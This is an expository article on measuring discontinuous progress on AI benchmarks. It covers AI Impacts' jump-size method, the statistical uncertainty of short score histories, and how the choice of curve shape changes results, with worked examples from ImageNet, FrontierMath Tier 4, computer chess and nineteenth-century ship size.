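# Estimating the earlier trend from short AI benchmark histories

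## Expressing a jump in years of earlier progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare results across systems and over time. The tasks might be several hundred mathematics problems, with the score being the percentage a system solves, or a large set of photographs, with the score being how often the system mislabels them. A record is a result that beats every earlier result on the same benchmark. On most benchmarks, results climb over time. The earlier trend is a curve fitted to the results from before a chosen date, and the earlier rate is the slope of that curve in score per year.

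When a new system beats the old record by a wide margin, the margin alone does not show whether the result is ahead of trend. Ten percentage points may be a month of ordinary progress on one benchmark and five years of it on another, and a gain in chess rating cannot be compared directly with a fall in labelling errors. Analysts therefore often convert the margin into years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the years that actually passed gives the jump size. A jump size of three years means that the result arrived three years before the earlier trend would have reached it.

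Much of the interest in such a number comes from a dispute over whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly. AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, tried to inform that dispute with the history of other technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group reasoned that if advanced AI arrives in one large leap, it will arguably come sooner than forecasters predict, shift power more heavily, and be more disruptive and dangerous. In that case, the useful research is about preparation and warning signs. If AI stays on its trend lines, it makes more sense to ask when those lines will reach human ability. To get a baseline from past technologies, the group looked for cases in which ships, bridges, explosives and computers had leapt ahead.

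Developers have since written rates of progress into their safety rules. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold that is met when effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a threshold that is met when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Applying either rule requires an agreed earlier rate, as does calculating the size of a jump.

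### The calculation

AI Impacts worked on its cases from at least 2015, with methods that varied from person to person, and in 2019 tried to make them consistent. The result is AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each new point in a history, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Find the last result before the new one, with its date.
2. Estimate the earlier rate from the results up to that point.
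3. Divide the new gain by the earlier rate, which gives the number of years the earlier trend would have needed for the same gain.
4. Subtract the years that passed between the last result and the new one.

In one line:

**jump size = (new score − last score) / earlier rate − elapsed years**

In the group's example, the last result is 600 units, from five years ago, and progress has been 2 units a year. A new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate, and since only five years have passed, the jump size is 95 years. Comparing the new result with the trend gives the same answer. The trend would have reached 610 by then, and 800 is 190 units, or 95 years of progress, above that.

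The scores and dates in this example are on record, but the rate is an estimate, and the calculation divides by it. The same result would be 195 years ahead of trend at an estimated rate of 1 unit a year, and 45 years ahead at 4 units a year.

AI Impacts therefore limits when it calculates a rate. It requires at least two earlier points, since a single point has no slope. It also doesn't measure a point when it suspects that earlier data are missing or when the point's value is too ambiguous, although such a point can still help establish the trend for later ones. When the record gives only a range, such as 10 to 12 units in 1909, the group enters the figure it is confident of, which is 10. If the true value was higher, the next gain will look too big. The group says it may note the higher figure when it would make a difference to the next point.

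When a long history is missing, the group can sometimes still set an upper limit on the earlier trend. It had no long series for the size of the world's largest ship, so it had no proper trend to compare with the *Great Eastern*, the giant British steamship of the 1850s. It did have a series for the Royal Navy's biggest warships, and it knew that one recent warship had been the largest ship in the world. The overall record can never be below the Navy's, so if the two were equal shortly before the *Great Eastern*, the overall record cannot have been rising faster than the Navy's. The Navy's rate is therefore an upper limit on the earlier rate, and even at that limit the *Great Eastern* was far ahead of the trend.

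To estimate the earlier rate of progress, the researcher picks a stretch of the history that looks like one steady trend and divides the progress between its first and last points by the years between them, without fitting a line. Suppose a benchmark had yearly scores of 10, 11, 18 and 19. The average from first to last is 3 points a year, while a least-squares line through all four has a slope of 3.4. If the next year brings a score of 40, the jump size is 6 years by the first rate and about 5.2 by the second. AI Impacts argues that the endpoints are enough if the chosen stretch really is steady. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of stretch, which the group left to its researchers' judgement.

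Suppose that nothing happens for a century and then all of the progress expected in that century arrives at once. AI Impacts does not count this as a discontinuity, its word for a large jump, because it subtracts the years that have passed from the years of progress gained. In the earlier example, the last result would still be 600 and the new one 800, but 100 years would separate them instead of five. At the old rate of 2 units a year, the gain is worth 100 years, and 100 years have passed, so the jump size is zero. The jump size measures how early a result appeared relative to its expected date, and this one appeared on time. This assumes that the old rate remained the right expectation throughout the century. A researcher who had given up on that rate halfway through would get a different number.

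### Thresholds made for long histories

AI Impacts reports only jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, which it calls "substantial", and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". Across 38 trends it found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Nuclear weapons, for example, made a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these counts as something like an upper bound on how common jumps are in general. It marked 20 of the 88 as "robust", meaning that a researcher judged them to be clear breaks from an established trend.

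These thresholds suit histories that run for decades or centuries, and a few AI measures have them. The best chess program's rating on one long-running list had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition is a more typical case. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, has a reputation for starting the modern AI boom. AI Impacts compared it with earlier contest results and found no jump of more than ten years, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But the contest data went back only two years, and a jump of four or five years would fall below the threshold even though it would be large in a field that changes this fast.

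### Why AI histories are short

ImageNet had little history before AlexNet because its contest was held once a year and AlexNet came in the third round. Other benchmarks accept results at any time but still have little history, mainly because they are new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, all open as of August 2026, which a system must prove or disprove in a form that a computer can check. The best of the five AI systems tested scored 3%. Because all five results arrived together, they give no information about the speed of progress.

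Other benchmarks become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top systems and are close to the highest level anyone has observed. They examined 60 text benchmarks for language models, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical error in that gap. By this test, 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated. Among benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

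The exact count is uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues used a larger error term than the textbook one to stop benchmarks with huge test sets from dominating, and a larger error makes top systems look more alike. With the textbook term, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Top systems can also bunch together at a low score, so a benchmark among the 29 is not necessarily finished. Still, a two-year history that is already flat at the top has few useful points.

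FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in November 2024, the best systems solved 2% of it. By December, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25%, as Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 420*. This jump cannot be expressed in years under AI Impacts' rules, because the benchmark had scores from only one earlier date. The two scores are also not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI ran the o3 evaluation itself, by a different method and perhaps on a different selection of problems.

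Epoch AI responded to such rapid gains by adding Tier 4, a harder section of 50 research-level problems, and the score history started again from near zero. The best score at the launch on 11 July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% a few days later. Epoch AI scores systems on the 48 problems it keeps private, so one problem is worth about two points and the two figures differ by less than one problem. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

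The test changed while these scores were coming in. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised tenfold the amount of text a system may read and write per problem, and re-ran only a selection of recent, high-scoring models. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two problems and adjusted earlier scores. In June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. On the corrected set, 量子位 gives scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and 量子位 reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

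An analyst who wants an earlier rate for Astra's result therefore has fourteen months of data, split between two versions of the test. Unless someone has rerun the older models on the new version, joining the halves means assuming that 38% on the old set and 38% on the new one are the same achievement. Tier 4 also has no room for another jump. Scores rose from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, or about 79 points a year. The next record can add at most 2.4 points, which is eleven days of progress at that rate, so any system that appears more than eleven days after Astra will fall behind the trend even with a perfect score.

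Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, have risen faster still. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and the April revision of its paper gives the best score at release as 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the benchmark's standard interface, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a commentary by the software vendor MindStudio. OpenAI claims 99.9% for the same model in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The scores differ by 37 points because they come from different harnesses, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its moves. Only the 62.7% is a fair comparison with the 0.50% from March, because a trend that switched harnesses would count gains from the software as progress by the model.

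Percentage scores cannot go above 100%, which is partly why researchers also use the time horizon, a measure with no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a collection of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each attempt.

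Progress in time horizons is usually expressed as a doubling time, and the jump size can be calculated the same way by counting doublings instead of points. Suppose horizons had been doubling every six months, and a new model has eight times the horizon of the last one, which came out six months earlier. An eightfold increase is three doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the half year between the two releases gives a jump size of one year.

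That calculation assumed that horizons grow by doubling, that six months was the right doubling time, and that the last model was the right starting point. Every estimate of a jump size involves such choices, whether or not the analyst mentions them. The analyst must choose the shape of the curve, which may be a straight line, an exponential or something else, and the window of earlier time used to estimate the rate. The analyst must also decide which results count, since a history made only of records can have a different slope from one that includes every result submitted.

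## How much two, three or five earlier results can tell

Even if the analyst fits a straight line to all the earlier results, the estimated jump size can be badly wrong. This is because the calculation divides by the earlier rate of progress, and a handful of results gives only a rough estimate of that rate.

### Dividing by an uncertain rate

On an invented benchmark scored in percent, the best system scored 30 in one year and 34 in the next, and a new system scored 50 a year later. The earlier rate is 4 points a year, so the new gain of 16 points equals four years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that passed gives a jump size of 3 years.

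Now suppose each of the two earlier scores could be wrong by 1.5 points in either direction, which is the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) for a score near 30% on a test of about 930 questions. If the true values were 28.5 and 35.5, the earlier rate was 7 points a year, the new gain was 14.5 points, and the jump size is about 1.1 years. If they were 31.5 and 32.5, the rate was 1 point a year, the gain was 17.5 points, and the jump size is 16.5 years. With errors of 2 points, both true scores could have been 32. The earlier rate would then be zero, and no number of years at that rate would produce the gain.

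The same errors matter much less when the analyst measures the lead in points. The earlier trend would have reached 38 by the third year, so the new system is 12 points above it. Errors of 1.5 points could make that lead as small as 7.5 points or as large as 16.5, but the new system is well ahead of the trend in every case. The uncertainty becomes large when the analyst converts the lead into years.

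The range is also lopsided. Its low end is 2 years below the central answer of 3 and its high end is 13.5 years above it, so averaging pushes the answer upward. If the four combinations of errors are equally likely, the earlier rate still averages exactly 4 points a year, but the four jump sizes are about 1.1, 2.6, 3.4 and 16.5 years, which average 5.9. Their median is still 3.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers who divide one measured quantity by another, describes a worse problem. If the error in the denominator follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the ratio has no expected value. Averaging the jump sizes from a million simulated histories will not give a stable number, because one rate very close to zero can produce a jump size that outweighs all the others. Some simulated rates will also fall slightly below zero. These produce huge negative jump sizes, although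 the new result in those histories is even further from what the trend would have delivered, so even medians and percentiles need care.

### What is left over after fitting a line

In the example, the error of 1.5 points was an assumption. The two scores can't be used to estimate it, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points, however noisy they are. A third result usually misses the line, and the size of the miss is the first evidence of how much results scatter. A line has two adjustable numbers, its height and slope, so n results leave n − 2 independent pieces of information about the scatter, called degrees of freedom.

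Analysts usually report a 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus some multiple of its standard error. Over many repetitions, intervals made this way should contain the true value 95% of the time. With plenty of data, the multiple is 1.96. When the analyst has to estimate the scatter from a few results, the multiple has to be larger because those results may lie close to the line by luck. It is 12.7 with three results, 4.3 with four and 3.2 with five.

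Suppose the invented benchmark had also scored 27 in the year before the 30. The best line through 27, 30 and 34 rises 3.5 points a year and passes within a third of a point of every score. The estimated scatter around the line is 0.41 points, and the standard error of the slope is 0.29. Multiplying the standard error by 12.7 gives a margin of 3.7 points a year, so the 95% interval for the earlier rate runs from −0.2 to 7.2, which means that even scores this close to a line are compatible with no progress.

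The margin shrinks quickly as results accumulate. The table assumes yearly results that keep the same scatter of 0.41 points.

| Earlier results | Degrees of freedom | 95% multiplier | Margin on the earlier rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | no estimate |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | ±3.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | ±0.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | ±0.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.3 | ±0.1 |

Part of the improvement comes from the smaller multiplier and the rest from the longer time span, since a half-point error tilts a nine-year line much less than a two-year line. Ten results from a single month would not give the same benefit.

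### An interval with no upper end

The analyst has to convert an interval for the earlier rate into an interval for the jump size. The statistician Fieller published the standard method for ratios in 1940. The analyst tests each date at which the earlier trend might have reached the new score, and keeps the dates that the data do not contradict at the 95% level.

For the history of 27, 30 and 34 followed by 50, the best estimate of the jump size is 3.6 years. Fieller's method gives a lower limit of 0.7 years and no upper limit, because the test does not reject a trend that rises by only a hundredth of a point a year, which would have needed more than a thousand years to reach 50. The test does not reject some gently falling trends either, so the method also includes dates more than a century in the past, when those lines would have passed through 50. An analyst can ignore those dates. Using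 the multiplier of 1.96 would have given an interval of 2.8 to 4.7 years, which is far more precise than three results can justify.

Fieller's method gives an ordinary interval when the denominator's own 95% interval excludes zero. Otherwise, it gives either all values outside some gap, as in this example, or every possible value. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes that people often find these unbounded results counter-intuitive.

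Other methods always return two finite limits. In the standard bootstrap, for example, the analyst redraws the data at random many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting ratios. But Franz describes a 1987 theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio may fall short of its stated confidence by any amount, so its "95%" interval might contain the true value far less than 95% of the time.

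Publishing a jump size only when its interval is finite doesn't help. Franz points out that the confidence level of results filtered this way can be arbitrarily low. An analyst who checks twenty short benchmark histories and reports only the three with finite intervals has selected the three in which the earlier rate looked most certain, perhaps by luck.

An analyst can use outside knowledge to set an upper limit. If AI systems were improving on every comparable test at the time, an earlier rate of a hundredth of a point a year is not believable, and the analyst can exclude it. The upper limit then depends on that judgement and on the evidence from other benchmarks. Pooling methods try to use that evidence systematically.

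### Where the scatter comes from

Scores stray from a smooth trend for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One reason is test-set sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. On the 48 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 38% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Related questions, such as several about the same passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and allowing for this made some standard errors more than three times as large.

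Sampling error alone can make a jump size unbounded. With 930 questions, the invented gain from 30 to 34 has a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 points, slightly more than the gain itself, if the two errors are independent. The margin is usually smaller if both systems answered the same questions, because an unusually easy set helps both. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, reports that chance often explains a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions. In one public comparison, a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

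More questions reduce sampling error, but the results still depend on which teams entered. ImageNet's two-year history before AlexNet depends on who took part in two contests. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace's 2013 report on how fast software improves, gives an example from programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Two compilations list solving times for the same problem in 1994. One gives 1,805 seconds and the other 311, possibly because the compilers picked different programs as the best of that year. The starting point of a trend estimated from 1994 would therefore differ almost sixfold depending on which compilation was used.

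Results can also share an error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources and that evaluation procedures changed over time. If one organisation produced all five results in a history and changed its procedure after the third, the change shifts the last two together, so the five results give less information about the trend than five independent ones would.

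The last source of scatter is real variation in progress. Some years bring several advances and others bring none, so the scores would be uneven even if every test were perfect and every system took it. Only more years of data help with this. With two or three results, an analyst can't separate this variation from the other kinds of scatter. The analyst can work out only the sampling error from the number of questions, so an error bar based on that alone understates the uncertainty in the trend.

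### How well short histories have predicted

Older technologies have long enough records to show how much real progress varies. For *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Then they ran hindcasts, forecasting from a past year with only the data available by then and comparing the forecast with what happened next.

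Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a lucky year later progress starts from the new level, whereas in an ordinary line fit the next result should return to the line. The best estimate of the drift is the average yearly change from the first value to the last, so the endpoint method of AI Impacts suits a history in which shocks last. The results in the middle don't affect this estimate, but they do show how large the yearly shocks are.

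To forecast, the researcher extends the estimated drift from the latest value. If m is the number of yearly changes used in the estimate and τ is the number of years ahead, then

**expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

where the error is in units of the estimated yearly scatter. The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which pile up however well the analyst knows the drift. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which grows in proportion to the distance of the forecast. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the history goes back. The fraction in front allows for having estimated the scatter itself from only m changes.

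With five yearly changes (six yearly results), the typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly scatter one year ahead and 4.5 times five years ahead. With sixteen changes, the figures are 1.1 and 2.8. With three changes (m = 3, or four yearly results), the formula divides by zero and the expected squared error is infinite. A forecaster can still calculate a 95% interval in that case, using the larger multipliers above, but an average of squared errors is no longer meaningful. Most of the benchmark histories considered here have about four yearly results or fewer.

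Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with m = 5 on 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance as predicted, but their squares were about twice the predicted size. The main reason was that the changes were not independent, as good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad ones. When they added a correlation between neighbouring years, the model matched the errors well. Each series was too short for them to estimate a separate correlation, so they had to use one for all 53 technologies. The value that matched the forecast errors, 0.63, was well above the average of about 0.25 from the individual series, and they suspected that a single value was too simple.

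Forecast errors fell steadily as the history length m rose from 4 to 16, which suggests that the technologies kept roughly the same average rate over those periods. AI benchmarks may not do the same, and if they don't, old results can mislead.

The technologies that improved fastest also had the most uneven progress. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose costs fall by about 39% a year (0.5 on the logarithmic scale) has a yearly scatter of 0.40 on the same scale. With five yearly results, the 95% interval for the rate would be 0.5 ± 0.64, which includes zero. With six, it would be 0.5 ± 0.50, which only just excludes zero. By Fieller's criterion, the interval for a jump size for such a technology would usually have no upper limit until there were about six yearly results. More may be needed because of the correlation between years and because Farmer and Lafond had already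 dropped the 13 technologies without clear improvement. These figures are based on the costs of goods, so they are only a rough guide to benchmark scores, but AI is a fast-improving technology and there is little reason to expect its progress to be unusually smooth.

A second forecasting method applied to the same history is a weaker check than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this kind of forecast with one based on experience curves, in which costs fall as total production grows. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

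### Size and surprise

A large jump is not necessarily surprising. Its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, but how surprising it is depends on how far the new result lies from the forecast compared with how far past results have strayed. A 3-year jump is startling on a benchmark that has improved evenly for two decades, but may be ordinary on one whose yearly gains vary widely. For this reason, AI Impacts marked only some of its substantial jumps as robust. Many of the others were ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to make that trend very reliable.

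Having only a few earlier results also makes it hard to show that a new score is surprising. In the history of 27, 30 and 34, the yearly gains were 3 and 4 points, so a random walk with drift forecasts 37.5 for the next year. A score of 50 would be 12.5 points higher, or 14 times the standard error of the forecast. Chance would essentially never produce such a gap if there were plenty of data. But two gains leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the standard error, so chance produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

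Computer chess has a longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against each other and published their Elo ratings, which predict how often the stronger of two players wins. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the highest rating at the end of each year from a published list that the group had not verified, and assumed a linear trend. Every jump fell below the ten-year threshold, but the group called a 2008 jump, equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate, notable because progress had otherwise been very regular.

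The top year-end rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year, and then to 3,238 in 2008. That last gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the one year that passed gives a jump size of 4.3 years. The series rose steadily over decades, but the yearly gains were uneven, with a typical scatter of about 51 points. The 2008 gain exceeded the average by nearly five times that scatter, so it was surprising even for an uneven series. Even with 23 years of history, the earlier rate is uncertain by about 22 points a year in either direction, so the jump size could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 8 years.

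Shorter histories from the same list give very different answers. In 2006 the top rating rose by 94 points, a jump of 0.7 years when measured against the trend since 1984. An analyst who had only the 2004 and 2005 ratings, 2,800 and 2,808, would have calculated an earlier rate of 8 points a year and a jump of almost 11 years, enough for AI Impacts to call it substantial. An analyst who had only the 2005 to 2007 ratings when the 2008 result came out would have estimated the size of that jump better, at 3.8 years. But a random walk estimated from those three ratings produces a departure that large about 14% of the time, so this analyst would have had no good reason to call it a break from the trend.

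Part of the 2008 jump came from faster hardware. According to Grace, the association moved some programs to much faster computers in the same year that a new leader, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list, and the average program gained 120 points. Two other rating lists also jumped without changing their hardware, so better software probably accounts for much of the gain. Subtracting 120 points would cut the jump size to about 2.2 years. But the earlier rate of 57 points a year also includes gains from many hardware upgrades before 2008, and a fair figure for software alone would have to remove those too.

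## Linear, exponential and other curve shapes

Most of the jump sizes calculated so far are based on a straight-line trend. Other curves can pass through the same few results, and each gives a different jump size.

### Four curves through the same two results

The invented benchmark used earlier had scores of 30% and 34% in successive years. On a linear trend, the score rises by the same number of points every year, so the next score would be 38%. On an exponential trend, it grows by the same factor every year, and since 34 is about 1.13 times 30, the next score would be 38.5%. A logistic trend is an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs fastest halfway up, and levels off below a ceiling, which is 100% here. On a hyperbolic trend, the growth factor keeps rising, so the curve goes to infinity at a definite date, called its asymptote.

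Each of these curves has some quantity that changes by a fixed amount every year. For an exponential trend it is the logarithm of the score. For a hyperbolic trend it is the reciprocal, one divided by the score, which falls steadily and hits zero at the asymptote. For a logistic trend it is the log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Plotting that quantity in place of the score turns the curve into a straight line. Re-expressing scores like this is a transformation, so choosing a curve shape amounts to choosing a transformation and then fitting a line. If f stands for the transformation, the calculation becomes

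**jump size = (f(new score) − f(last score)) / yearly change in f − elapsed years**

The table applies this to a new score of 50 in the third year.

| Shape | Transformation | Forecast for year 3 | Forecast for year 11 | Jump size of a 50 in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 38.0 | 70 | 3.0 years |
| Logistic | log-odds | 38.2 | 73 | 2.6 years |
| Exponential | logarithm | 38.5 | 105 | 2.1 years |
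| Hyperbolic | reciprocal | 39.2 | none (infinite during year 9) | 1.4 years |

All four curves pass exactly through both earlier scores, because each has two adjustable numbers. A third score on trend wouldn't show which curve is right, because the forecasts for year 3 differ by 1.2 points and the standard error of a single score on this benchmark was about 1.5 points. By year 11 the forecasts are very different, and the exponential one is 105%, which is impossible.

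### Scores between 0% and 100%

A percentage score can't rise in a straight line for ever. At 4 points a year, the invented benchmark would reach 100% within 17 years and then have to stop. Quantities that shrink towards zero have the same problem. *Discontinuous Progress*, a study of technological records, looked at how long it takes to travel round the world. Under one of its models, the first spaceflight was almost unremarkable because it happened only a year away from its predicted date, but the same model would eventually have forecast negative travel times.

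Score curves also tend to bend well before they reach a limit. Most benchmarks mix a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. If systems improve steadily, the score climbs slowly at first, then quickly as they reach the medium-difficulty questions, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a similar reason for distrusting a straight line near the end of a benchmark. Going from 50% wrong to 49% is probably easier than going from 2% to 1%.

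Analysts can allow for this by taking the logarithm of the error rate, which counts halvings of the error. They can also use the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of questions per mistake, or the log-odds. The table shows how large a one-point improvement is on each scale.

| Fall in error rate | Raw error (points) | Log error (halvings) | Reciprocal error (questions per mistake) | Log-odds |
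|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 50% to 49% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.70 |

Log error and reciprocal error suit benchmarks on which systems already get most answers right, but they suit new, hard benchmarks poorly because the first few correct answers barely change the value on these scales. On the original FrontierMath Tier 4, the best scores went from about 5% to 13% and then to 38%. The second gain is 3.1 times the first in raw points, 3.9 times in log error and 4.8 times in reciprocal error, but only 1.4 times in log-odds. Progress would therefore look like a sudden leap in reciprocal error but closer to steady in log-odds.

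All three transformations break down at a perfect score, because the error rate is then zero, which has no logarithm or reciprocal. A system that solved one more problem on Tier 4 and went from 97.6% to 100% would make an infinite jump on any of these scales. In raw points, the same gain equals eleven days of progress at the benchmark's earlier rate. The true ceiling can also be below 100%. METR (2026), in a post on the limits of its time horizons, notes that a benchmark with faulty tasks could saturate at 98%. A system that had reached such a ceiling would appear to stop improving under any transformation.

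### AlexNet on four scales

Only two ImageNet contests came before AlexNet's, so AI Impacts called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". It estimated AlexNet's jump at 3 years of progress using the raw error rate, 4 using its logarithm and 6 using its reciprocal.

The winning error rates are enough to reproduce these figures. Winners in this contest mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, counting an image as correct if its true label was among the system's five guesses. The raw error fell by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet, and AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points. Dividing 9.4 by 2.4 gives 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the one year that passed leaves 2.9. The other rows, including an added one for log-odds, repeat the calculation on transformed scores.

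| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Jump size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Log-odds of a correct label | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.63 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| Log error (halvings from 100%) | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.61 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal error (images per mistake) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

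The estimated jump is larger on scales that give more weight to improvements at low error, because AlexNet's gain, from 25.8% to 16.4% error, came at lower error rates than the gains that set the earlier rate. Log-odds gives less extra weight to low error than log error does, so its estimate is closer to the one from raw error rates.

AI Impacts considered the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible than the raw error rate, because of the argument about halving a 2% error. The results of the next two contests don't support this. Among entries that used only the contest's own training images, the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, drops of 4.7 and 5.0 points. Raw error was therefore the steadiest of the four scales in the two years after AlexNet, while reciprocal error improved 2.6 times as much in the second year as in the first. The linear trend couldn't have lasted,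 because at 5 points a year the error would have reached zero after another sixteen months.

### AI Impacts' default rules

In its general method, AI Impacts expects trends to be linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and doesn't usually look for a better-fitting curve. It treats a trend that doesn't curve upward as linear, and leans towards exponential when the shape is ambiguous.

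There is a good argument for limiting the choice of curves, because a researcher who may try any curve can usually find one that also passes near the new result, which makes the jump disappear. Exponential growth is also common in technology. Favouring an exponential trend for a rising quantity tends to be cautious, because it predicts faster progress than a linear one and so makes the jump smaller. In the invented benchmark, the jump was 3.0 years on a linear trend and 2.1 years on an exponential one.

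For benchmark scores, however, the effect of the rule depends on whether the researcher records successes or failures. On an exponential trend, AlexNet's result gives a jump of 4.1 years when measured by error rate, but 2.6 years when measured by accuracy, which rose from 71.8% to 74.2% to 83.6%. Using error rate instead of accuracy therefore raises the estimate by more than half, even though the results are the same. Linear and log-odds trends don't have this problem. For log-odds, this is because the log-odds of an error is the log-odds of a success with the sign reversed.

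So the exponential default is reasonable for speeds or explosive yields, which have no upper limit near their present values, and for long histories, which have enough data to show when it is wrong. It is much harder to justify for a percentage score with two or three earlier results. AI Impacts didn't apply it automatically to AlexNet either, but reported all three answers.

### Four hundred years or eleven

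The choice of curve matters far more for the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with Royal Navy warships using an old measure of tonnage, calculated from a ship's length and width. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, while the Navy's record in 1852 was 3,759 tons, held by the *Duke of Wellington*. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* arrived 416 years early by tonnage and 407 years early by displacement, which is the weight of water a ship pushes aside.

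Naval tonnage grew faster than exponentially. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in a roughly straight line. In trillionths, this value was 149.8 in 1701, 61.8 in 1804 and 18.8 in 1852, so it fell by about 0.85 a year over the first century and 0.89 a year over the next half-century. If the line continued, the value would reach zero around 1870, when the tonnage itself would be infinite. AI Impacts puts the date at about 1869.

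This hyperbolic trend predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* reaches that maximum by tonnage, and AI Impacts gives a highest figure of 13 years across its two measures. The other jumps shrink as well. HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, is 77 years ahead of the exponential trend but 9 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Eleven naval ships have tonnage jumps of ten years or more on the usual assumptions, and none does on the hyperbolic trend.

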